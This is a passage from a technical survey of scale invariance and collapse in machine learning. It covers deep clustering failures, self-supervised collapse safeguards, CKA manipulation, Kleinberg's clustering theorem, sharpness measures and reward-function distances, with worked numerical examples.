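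In many cases, training drifted to a trivial solution in which many points had a probability close to 1/K for every cluster. The formula suggests why. Suppose a point gives probability p to the right cluster and divides the rest equally among the others, which are all equally far away. If its silhouette value for the right cluster is s, its value for each of the others is −s, so its score is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

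When the probabilities are uniform, all the weighted distances are equal, so s and the score are both 0. A point whose probability p for the right cluster is 0.3 scores −0.4s, which is worse than the score for uniform probabilities. The score is positive only when p exceeds one half, and with ten clusters p starts far below that if the assignments are nearly uniform.

Shrinking the points and centres can also make the probabilities more uniform if the small network's width stays the same. This width acts like the bandwidth in soft k-means.

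Vardakas and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of each point's cluster probabilities. This entropy is log K when the probabilities are uniform over the K clusters and 0 when one cluster has all the probability. With the penalty, their method had the highest average NMI on all nine datasets. It beat the best of DEC, IDEC and DCN by 0.02 to 0.06, but the standard deviation over ten runs was often about as large.

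The entropy penalty discourages uncertain assignments, but it doesn't discourage putting every point in one cluster. If every point gives the same cluster a probability of nearly 1, the silhouette is again 0 and the entropy is close to 0, so the total loss is lower than for uniform probabilities. Vardakas and colleagues start from a k-means solution, so training begins far from this arrangement, but neither clustering term rules it out.

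### Empty clusters and constant outputs

The one-cluster problem took a different form in an older method, DeepCluster. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) noted that training an image network directly on the k-means energy would set its features to zero. They instead alternated between running k-means on the network's features and training the network as a classifier to predict each image's cluster number.

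Scale has no influence on DeepCluster's clustering step, because the method reduces the features to 256 dimensions, whitens them (giving all directions equal variance and no correlation) and divides each vector by its length before running k-means. The gradient also doesn't pass through the k-means energy. Caron and colleagues still had to deal with two trivial solutions.

Even with scale removed, clusters can become empty, because a classifier that influences its own labels does best when all images have the same label. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* handles an empty cluster by picking a random non-empty cluster, using a slightly shifted copy of its centre as the empty cluster's new centre, and dividing its images between the two.

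Training can also fail when no cluster is empty. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 images belong to one cluster and the other ten each have a cluster to themselves. A network that ignores its input and always predicts the large cluster is right 99 per cent of the time. Caron and colleagues therefore sampled training images equally from all clusters. In the example, the constant prediction would then be right only one time in eleven.

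Neither repair makes the clusters meaningful, so Caron and colleagues checked them against the ImageNet labels, which they had not used in training. The agreement increased over time, but NMI between successive clusterings levelled off below 0.8, meaning that many images still regularly moved between clusters.

### Clusters too tight to correct

Clusters that stop changing can also be a problem. In *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering*, Miklautz, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied DEC, IDEC and DCN, whose performance improves quickly and then levels off. Periodically rerunning k-means on the current representations, a common remedy, barely changed the clusters in their experiments.

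Tightening the clusters can reinforce wrong assignments. Suppose an image of a 4 starts slightly closer to the centre of the 9s. The clustering loss pulls it towards that centre, away from the other 4s. When k-means runs again, the image is deep inside the wrong cluster, so it stays there. The silhouette and the ratio of within-group to total spread both improve anyway, because the clusters are tighter. On the USPS postal digits, DEC produced strongly compressed clusters that mixed different digits.

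To escape, Miklautz and colleagues blend the encoder's weights θ with freshly drawn random weights φ every 20 passes over the data:

θ ← 0.8θ + 0.2φ

The method does not reset the encoder's last layer, because doing so can disturb the representation too much. After the reset, it runs k-means again. The reset loosens the clusters, so any measure of compactness gets worse at first. In one run on USPS, agreement with the true labels dropped briefly and then rose steeply over the next eight passes. The method improved performance in 88 per cent of runs and took about 1.1 per cent more computing time.

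A temporary loss of tightness led to better groups, even though it worsened the scale-free tightness score. This is evidence against simply optimising that score as hard as possible.

### Collapse without shrinking

Self-supervised methods have a related problem even when they use no clusters. A network can match the two versions of each photograph perfectly by mapping every photograph to the same point. Normalising the vectors doesn't prevent this, because they can all lie at one point on the unit sphere.

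Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations differ but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. They compare designing safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) studies how collapse develops over time. Its simplest model has no network, only a movable label vector vᵢ and N movable sample vectors for each class i. The loss is the sum of squared distances between samples and their labels. If every sample has one label, each class settles at a weighted average of its starting positions, and the classes stay apart.

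Now suppose that a fraction r of the samples are paired with every label at once. These represent inputs that the network can't classify consistently. When everything has come to rest, the shared samples sit at the mean of the labels, v̄, and each label sits at the mean of its samples:

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

For any r above 0, this implies vᵢ = v̄, so all classes end up at the same point. The samples approach their labels at a rate γ, but the labels approach each other at only about γr. If 5 per cent of the samples are shared, the collapse is about 20 times slower than the fitting, so training can look successful for a long time. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned label vectors, where accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined as the closest labels drew together.

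In the model, the slow stage is itself a change of scale, because every label's distance from the mean shrinks by the same factor. Each ordinary sample would therefore keep the same nearest label until rounding errors became too large. The fall in accuracy suggests that the real networks also lost some structure.

### What stop-gradient changes

SimSiam and similar methods guard against collapse with a blocked gradient, called a stop-gradient. Yao and colleagues added a stop-gradient to their model and a trainable matrix W that transforms one side of each comparison. The two sides take turns as the fixed target.

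Without the stop-gradient, and with r above 0, the classes can still come to rest only at a single point. The stop-gradient allows other resting states. With two classes in one dimension and r = 0.1, for example, the labels can stay at 1 and −1 if W is √0.9 (about 0.949), the ordinary samples are at 1.054 and −1.054, and the shared samples are at 0. The loss is not at its minimum, since W times the label at 1 gives 0.949, while the corresponding samples are at 1.054. Ordinary gradient descent would reduce this error by pulling the classes together, but with the stop-gradient all the updates are zero.

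Labels at 5 and −5, with the samples moved out to match, would be equally stable. The stop-gradient therefore removes the pressure to shrink but doesn't set a scale, so the final distance between classes depends on where training starts.

Removing scale also doesn't prevent collapse along every direction. Apart from directions that W erases, W² has eigenvalues of 1 and 1 − r in the resting states. The labels coincide along directions with eigenvalue 1 and can differ only along those with eigenvalue 1 − r. Yao and colleagues found that some pairs of classes can merge while the average separation remains adequate, so they also tracked the smallest distance between any two labels. They warn that complete collapse is still possible in rare or very long runs.

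Networks that combine several safeguards can learn real clusters. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) trains a stack of modules on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of hidden symbols. Each module predicts neighbouring symbols, then groups similar predictions together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets. With enough data, the network recovered the hidden symbols. The amount of data it needed grew roughly as m^2.9, where m is the number of ways to expand each symbol, while the theory predicts m^3. The researchers knew the grammar, so they could compare the learned groups with the true ones.

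### Variance, covariance and a Gaussian target

*VICReg* (2021) uses explicit penalties instead of a stop-gradient. One term pulls the two versions of an image together. A variance term penalises every coordinate whose standard deviation over a batch of images falls below 1. For d coordinates it is

(1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

where zⱼ is the jth coordinate and ε is 0.0001. A covariance term adds up the squared covariances between different coordinates and divides by d.

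Both penalties are needed. Halving all the representations divides the covariance term by 16, so without the variance term a network could lower the covariance term by shrinking the representations. Without the covariance term, the network could make all coordinates copies of one another, which would put every point on a line.

Requiring each coordinate to have variance 1 and each pair to have covariance 0 still allows other degenerate arrangements. For example, draw x from a standard normal distribution and let y be x or −x, depending on a fair coin flip. These coordinates meet both requirements, yet all the points lie on two crossing lines. Balestriero and LeCun use such an X-shaped distribution as a test case. They also prove that matching any finite number of moments (quantities such as the mean and variance) doesn't determine a distribution.

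LeJEPA pushes the whole distribution towards a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in all directions. At each training step, it projects the representations onto random directions and compares each projection with a one-dimensional bell curve. For the X shape, projecting onto one of the lines puts half the points at exactly zero, which no bell curve does. Drawing 16 new directions at each step easily outperformed using thousands of fixed ones.

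The table applies the penalties to five arrangements in two dimensions. Except in the first row, both coordinates have variance 1.

| Arrangement | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty | Matches the Gaussian target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at one point | 0.99 | 0 | No |
| Two identical coordinates | 0 | 1 | No |
| Two crossing lines | 0 | 0 | No |
| Four tight clusters at the corners of a square | 0 | 0 | No |
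| Gaussian cloud unrelated to the labels | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The fourth row is a serious problem for anyone who wants clusters, because the Gaussian target penalises them along with the degenerate arrangements. Balestriero and LeCun, who had a different aim, prove that for a given total variance the Gaussian cloud minimises certain prediction errors when the later task is unknown. A large image network trained this way reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with only a linear classifier trained on top.

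The last row is possible because a distribution doesn't specify which input maps to which point. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a similar point with three independent coin flips t, a and b, each 1 or −1, with t as the label. One representation keeps t and a, and another keeps a and b. Both representations have the same covariance and the same score on the training objective in question, but the first allows perfect classification and the second is no better than guessing. If t, a and b were independent Gaussian numbers and the label were the sign of t, both representations would match LeJEPA's target exactly. Only the term that compares two versions of an image could favour the first, and only if the versions share t more reliably than b.

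In ImageNet experiments, the representation with the highest effective rank (175 out of a possible 192) reached 7.0 per cent accuracy. Another had an effective rank of 27 and reached 3.3 per cent, although a fixed network could predict it far better than the first. These were short runs with two random seeds per method, so the low accuracies are weak evidence of what longer training would achieve.

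### How a small constant restores a preference for scale

Programmers often add a small constant ε to a formula to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Vivekananda and colleagues work out the effect on scale for an objective that rewards representations a fixed network can predict. With a single coordinate, the score is

½ log₂((C + ε) / (R + ε))

where C is the variance of the representation and R is the part left unexplained, including a small penalty on the predictor's weights. Multiplying the representation by a multiplies C and R by a², which has the same effect as dividing ε by a². If ε is 0, the score ignores scale. Otherwise it increases with a whenever the network can predict anything at all. For C = 1, R = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the score is 0.44. It drops to 0.03 at a tenth of the scale and rises to 0.50 at ten times the scale.

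Vivekananda and colleagues give every representation length 1, which makes uniform rescaling impossible. They conclude that ε and the treatment of scale are part of the objective's definition.

A low clustering ratio means tight groups. The position of the constant ε in the ratio determines whether shrinking or enlarging the points lowers it without changing their structure. In the example of four points on a line, the within-group spread W is 0.04, the total spread T is 4.04, and ε is 0.01.

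| Scale of the points | W / T | W / (T + ε) | (W + ε) / (T + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0123 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.206 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 | 0.962 |

If the constant is only in the denominator, shrinking the points a hundredfold gives a better score than making the groups twice as tight, which gives 0.0025. If it is in the numerator too, shrinking the points makes the score much worse, so the optimiser can improve the score by enlarging them.

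The effect of ε depends on its size relative to the spread, T. For W/(T + ε), the slope of the logarithm of the ratio against the logarithm of the scale is 2ε/(T + ε). If ε is 10⁻⁸ and T is about 4, the slope is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible. But if something else, such as weight decay, shrinks the points until T is also 10⁻⁸, the slope is 1, half that of the k-means energy itself.

The constant in *VICReg* instead has the side effect of weakening the variance penalty when a representation is close to collapse. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.001, the gradient that pushes the points apart is only about a tenth of what it would be without the constant. If the points coincide, the penalty is 0.99 but its gradient is zero.

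### Changing CKA without changing the network

A similarity measure such as CKA can mislead even when it is used only as an outside check and not as a training target. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that CKA is sensitive to outliers and to changes that keep the classes linearly separable. They also found that it is easy to manipulate without substantially changing what a network does. In a workshop version, *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, they used optimisation to search for such manipulations.

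Moving one class can change CKA even when the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the first coordinate is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Now move all the dogs along the first coordinate until they are ten times as far from the cats. The next layer can compensate exactly by dividing its weights for that coordinate by ten and adjusting its biases. But CKA between the old and new representations is only 0.20, because the enlarged coordinate dominates the inner products. Moving the dogs even further brings it close to 0.10.

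Irrelevant noise can have a similar effect. A derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise can reduce CKA between otherwise identical representations to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the original representation uses and P is the number of samples. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.1.

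An outlier can inflate CKA. If two unrelated networks both map the same input extremely far from all the others, that input dominates both sets of inner products, and CKA approaches 1. In language models, the first tokens are natural candidates for such outliers because their vectors are very long.

CKA tends towards 1 when coordinates outnumber samples. For small samples, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version that corrects this. Debiasing doesn't prevent these manipulations, since the two versions agree when there are many samples.

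Ding, Denain and Steinhardt propose testing whether a similarity measure responds to changes that affect what a network does, and whether it stays the same under changes that don't. CKA fails the second test when the dogs move and the next layer compensates. A shared outlier can make it fail the first, because the other inputs could change places with almost no effect on the score.

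## Which transformations a measure should ignore

CKA's sensitivity to moving the dogs is a fault when measuring what a network does, but not when comparing the shapes of two clouds of points. Theorists have studied how to choose the right invariances for clustering, the flatness of a network's loss, and reward functions.

### Kleinberg's theorem

A clustering rule takes the distances between some points and returns a partition, which is a division of the points into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three conditions on such a rule:

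- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive constant doesn't change the partition.
- **Richness:** for every possible partition, there are distances that make the rule return it.
- **Consistency:** the partition stays the same if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks.

No rule can meet all three conditions, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose one did. Richness implies that there are distances d₁ for which the rule puts every point in its own group, and other distances d₂ for which it doesn't. Multiply d₂ by a constant large enough that every distance exceeds its counterpart in d₁. Scale invariance implies that some points still share a group. But going from d₁ to the enlarged d₂ increases every distance, and all distances in d₁ are between groups, so consistency implies that every point stays alone, which is a contradiction.

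With three or more points, any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a method that joins the closest points first and counts every connected chain as one group. Which condition fails depends on when the joining stops:

| When joining stops | Points at 0, 1, 3 | Points at 0, 10, 30 | Points at 0, 1, 10 | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At two groups | {0, 1}, {3} | {0, 10}, {30} | {0, 1}, {10} | Richness |
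| Above a distance of 1.5 | {0, 1}, {3} | All separate | {0, 1}, {10} | Scale invariance |
| Above 0.3 of the largest distance | All separate | All separate | {0, 1}, {10} | Consistency |

The limit of 1.5 is a fixed length, like the bandwidth in soft k-means. Replacing it with a fraction of the largest distance makes the grouping independent of scale, but then a distant point can affect whether two others are grouped together. In the last row, moving the third point from 3 to 10 merges the first two, although the distance between them is unchanged.

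### The same conditions for quality measures

The best-known reply, Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), keeps Kleinberg's conditions but applies them to measures that score a given partition instead of rules that choose one. Scale invariance then means that multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Richness means that every partition except the two trivial ones (a single group, or every point alone) has the best score for some set of distances. Consistency means only that tightening the groups and moving them apart never worsens the partition's score.

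This version of consistency is weaker because it allows another partition to improve more. Suppose six groups move apart so that they form three distant pairs. The division into six is no worse than before, but a division into three may now be better. Under Kleinberg's condition, a rule cannot switch to the division into three. *Clustering Redemption* makes a similar objection to that condition, using a cluster that separates into two smaller ones as its points move closer together.

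One of Ackerman and Ben-David's measures, the weakest link, meets all three conditions. Any two points in the same group can be joined by a chain of steps through the group, and the best chain is the one whose longest step is shortest. The weakest link is the largest step in any pair's best chain, divided by the shortest distance between groups, so lower values are better. For the four points on a line, it is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, both before and after halving every coordinate. Tightening the groups lowers it to 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05.

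Their main proof uses another measure, Relative Margin, and has a gap. Relative Margin chooses one point per group as its centre. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second-nearest, whichever group the point belongs to. The score is the lowest average of these ratios over all choices of centres, and lower is better. Suppose the points are at 0, 10 and 11, with the first two in one group. The score is 0.1, which is good, because 10 is close to the other group's centre. Moving the middle point to 5.5 brings it closer to its partner and farther from the other group, yet the score worsens to 0.5. Dividing the distance to the point's own centre by the distance to the nearest other centre would close the gap.

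The ratio of within-group to total spread, which Ackerman and Ben-David consider in inverted form, ignores scale but fails richness, because splitting a group lowers it. With four centres for the four points, the ratio is zero. It is therefore useful for comparing networks only when they have the same number of clusters.

Even a measure that meets all three conditions can be absurd. Ackerman and Ben-David's example doubles the score whenever two particular points are in different groups. They exclude it by adding a fourth condition, that the score must not depend on the identity of the points.

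### Flat minima and equivalent networks

A more definite criterion exists for a network's weights. A measure meant to describe what a network does should ignore any change that leaves its function unchanged, such as neuron-wise rescaling. The longest-running test of this principle concerns flat minima. Since the 1990s, many researchers have suspected that a network generalises better (does better on new data) if its loss rises only slowly around the trained weights. The steepness of this rise is called sharpness.

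Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, multiplies its input by uv and has the loss (uv − 1)². At any minimum, the matrix of second derivatives has the eigenvalues 0 and 2(u² + v²). The larger eigenvalue, which measures sharpness, is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10, v = 0.1, although both networks return their input unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) rescales the weights of ReLU networks in the same way to build equivalent models at arbitrarily sharper minima. Sharpness measured this way can't explain generalisation, because the equivalent models generalise equally well.

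The zero eigenvalue can also mislead. It belongs to the direction in which u grows and v shrinks while uv stays at 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) warns against reading such flat directions as evidence that a network is simple or robust.

*ASAM* (2021) introduced a fix called adaptive sharpness, which is measured by changing each weight in proportion to its size. If u changes by a fraction a and v by a fraction b, the product becomes uv(1 + a)(1 + b). This depends only on uv, a and b, so adaptive sharpness is the same at both minima. The paper reports that this invariance strengthens the correlation between sharpness and generalisation.

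### Does adaptive sharpness predict generalisation?

The correlation did not hold up in larger experiments. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proved that adaptive sharpness does not change under any multiplicative change of weights that preserves the function, then compared it with test error using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two quantities rank all models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

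For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation τ between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 versions of BERT, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Among 200 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatter networks had lower errors when compared with others trained on the same image alterations. Across all 200, however, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure first normalised the outputs. In these experiments, adaptive sharpness mainly tracked the step size used in training, which can help or harm generalisation.

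A simple model shows how an invariant measure can still be the wrong one. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and only their product βᵢ affects the output. With a suitable choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two solutions:

| Solution β | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
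|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 1.5 |

Both measures ignore rescaling, but they rank the solutions in opposite orders. The average-case version suits tasks where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case version suits tasks where many matter about equally. The network's symmetries don't determine which kind of task it is.

### The larger symmetry of attention

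Adaptive sharpness might have failed on transformers because it doesn't remove all their symmetries. Attention uses the matrices Q and K only through the product QᵀK. Replacing Q by MQ and K by (Mᵀ)⁻¹K leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix M, including ones that mix coordinates. The two matrices that produce an attention layer's output can be changed in the same way without affecting their product. If all four matrices are square, half of the layer's parameters are redundant.

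da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, therefore defined geodesic sharpness. They treat all equivalent weights as a single point and measure how much the loss can rise within a short distance of it, in the curved space that these points form. They computed two versions, which measure distance differently. The table shows τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. A positive value means that flatter models have smaller gaps.

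| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 ImageNet classifiers | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 versions of BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Removing the larger symmetry strengthened the correlation in every case, so the incomplete invariance had hidden a real relationship. But the sign of the correlation depends on the task. The sharpest models had the smallest gaps among the ImageNet classifiers, while the flattest did among the BERT models. Someone who knew only that a new model was flat couldn't predict whether its gap would be small or large. da Silva and colleagues accept that this limits the measure as a predictor.

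The evidence is better for relative flatness, a measure that combines the curvature of the loss with the size of a layer's weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a study of grokking in which relative flatness consistently predicted when networks would start to generalise. Training that pushed networks away from flat solutions also delayed generalisation considerably, which suggests a causal link.

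However, the training in that study used an approximation that is not fully invariant. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that a softmax classifier has one row of weights per class, and that adding the same vector to every row leaves all its probabilities unchanged. The approximation contains the sum of squared weights, which does change. With two classes and a single feature, adding 1 to each row turns 1 and −1 into 2 and 0, which raises the sum of squares from 2 to 4.

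In 45 paired tests, Opazo trained equivalent models for one step. When the shifts between the models were large, training on the approximation made their predictions diverge, but subtracting the average row first kept the predictions aligned. Longer runs on CIFAR-10 showed that such training can suppress generalisation substantially and reversibly. The evidence that it specifically delays generalisation after memorisation was less consistent.

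A proof could also establish relevance. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves that flatness measured with the symmetries removed limits how sensitive a network is to small changes in its inputs, and therefore limits its error on new data. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data exactly and that new inputs lie close to training inputs. The result is an upper limit, so a sharper network might still generalise just as well.

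### When equivalent weights train differently

Networks with the same function can still respond differently to further training. In the two-weight network, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the step size times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below 2. With a step size of 0.1, this product is 0.4 at u = v = 1, but about 20 at u = 10, v = 0.1. Training would therefore settle at the first minimum and jump away from the second. Ordinary sharpness predicts this difference, but adaptive sharpness can't because it is the same at both minima.

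More generally, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) prove in *Neural Thermodynamics* that finite steps and random batches of data act approximately like an extra loss term proportional to the average squared gradient. This term breaks nearly every continuous symmetry that changes the length of the weight vector, including neuron-wise rescaling. A measure of what a network computes now should therefore ignore all transformations that preserve the network's function, but a measure meant to predict how training will continue should not ignore all of them.

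Training on an invariant measure raises the same difficulty. If a loss depends only on uv, a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to u² + v². The step therefore changes the product about 50 times as much at u = 10, v = 0.1 as at u = v = 1, even though the loss is the same. Equivalent networks can thus learn at different speeds under an invariant loss.

### Distances between reward functions

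In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward function R, which assigns a number to each transition from a state s to a next state s′. The agent's policy determines its action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Researchers often want to know how close a learned reward function is to the intended one. Comparing their values directly is misleading, because reward functions with very different values can reward the same behaviour.

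Multiplying R by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which ignores both changes. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping. If the reward doesn't depend on the action and all transitions count equally, the standard form is

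C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for transitions out of s, and M is the average over all transitions. If ρ is the correlation between two standard forms, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 to 1, and a positive scale factor has no effect on it.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between two places, A and B, and γ is 0.5. Reward 1 gives 8 for moving from A to B. Reward 2 is Reward 1 plus shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, all doubled. Reward 3 gives 8 for staying in B.

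| Transition | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Standard form 1 | Standard form 2 | Standard form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −1 |
| A to B | 8 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| B to B | 0 | −4 | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

The standard form of reward 2 is exactly twice that of reward 1, so the EPIC distance between them is 0, even though reward 2 seems to penalise returning to A. Under both, the best policy is to keep moving back and forth. Under reward 3, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Its standard form has a correlation of −0.12 with that of reward 1, which gives a distance of 0.75.

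EPIC can also treat rewards as different when the difference has no effect. Suppose a locked door makes it impossible to stay in B. A reward that gives 8 for moving from A to B and 8 for staying in B would then agree with reward 1 on every possible transition, yet the EPIC distance between them with equal weights is 0.53. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the related criticism that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate. It proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

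*STARC* (2023) generalises EPIC into a recipe: convert each reward function to a standard form, divide it by its size, and measure the distance between the results. It also addresses relevance by proving that STARC distances give upper and lower limits on regret, the reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function. Invariance alone would not give these limits.

### Measures that ignore too much

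A measure can also err by ignoring too many transformations. A version of EPIC that used ρ² instead of ρ would ignore multiplication by −1 as well. A reward and its negative would then be at distance 0, even though an agent trained on one would do as badly as possible on the other.

A measure of network quality called α has a less obvious form of this error. It describes the distribution of the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix, and its supporters consider a value between 2 and 6 a sign of good training. Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves α unchanged, but so does rotating the layer's inputs or outputs, which usually ruins what the network computes.

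Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested α on 100 small networks trained on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent. Replacing any one layer with new random weights cut accuracy to about chance, yet α often stayed near 5. They also trained networks with fixed singular values, so that only the directions could change. Accuracy was similar with α fixed at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, so these networks learned the task entirely through directions, which α ignores.

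α also ignores too little. Resetting the fourth layer to its weights from before training cost only 1.4 points of accuracy, and the network gave the same answer as before for 97 per cent of test images. But resets like this often moved α far outside the supposedly good range.

A similarity measure for representations shouldn't ignore every invertible linear map, because some of these maps change which points are close together. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) nearly coincide, but an invertible map can send them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance gives the same value for all representations whose vectors are linearly independent. If there are at least as many coordinates as points, such a measure can't distinguish two tight clusters from evenly spread points.

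The principle of functional equivalence has a problem in deep clustering. In an autoencoder with linear layers on both sides of the representation, the decoder can undo any invertible map M of the representation, so the rebuilt inputs don't change. If rebuilding the inputs were the network's only function, a measure would have to ignore every M, and with enough coordinates it would contain no information about clusters. The same freedom to choose M makes some cosine similarities arbitrary.

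The solution is to count the cluster assignments as part of what the network computes. M must then preserve which centre is nearest for every arrangement of points and centres. The only linear maps that do this are rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Shifts also do it, but they aren't linear. A clustering measure should therefore ignore all of these but change when one coordinate is stretched relative to another.

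Adding an output can make scale matter again. Suppose the system also flags any input whose representation is more than 2 units from every centre. Halving the coordinates of the points and centres would not change the assignments, but the system would stop flagging inputs whose nearest centre used to be between 2 and 4 units away. For that system, a change of scale is trivial only if the threshold scales by the same factor.
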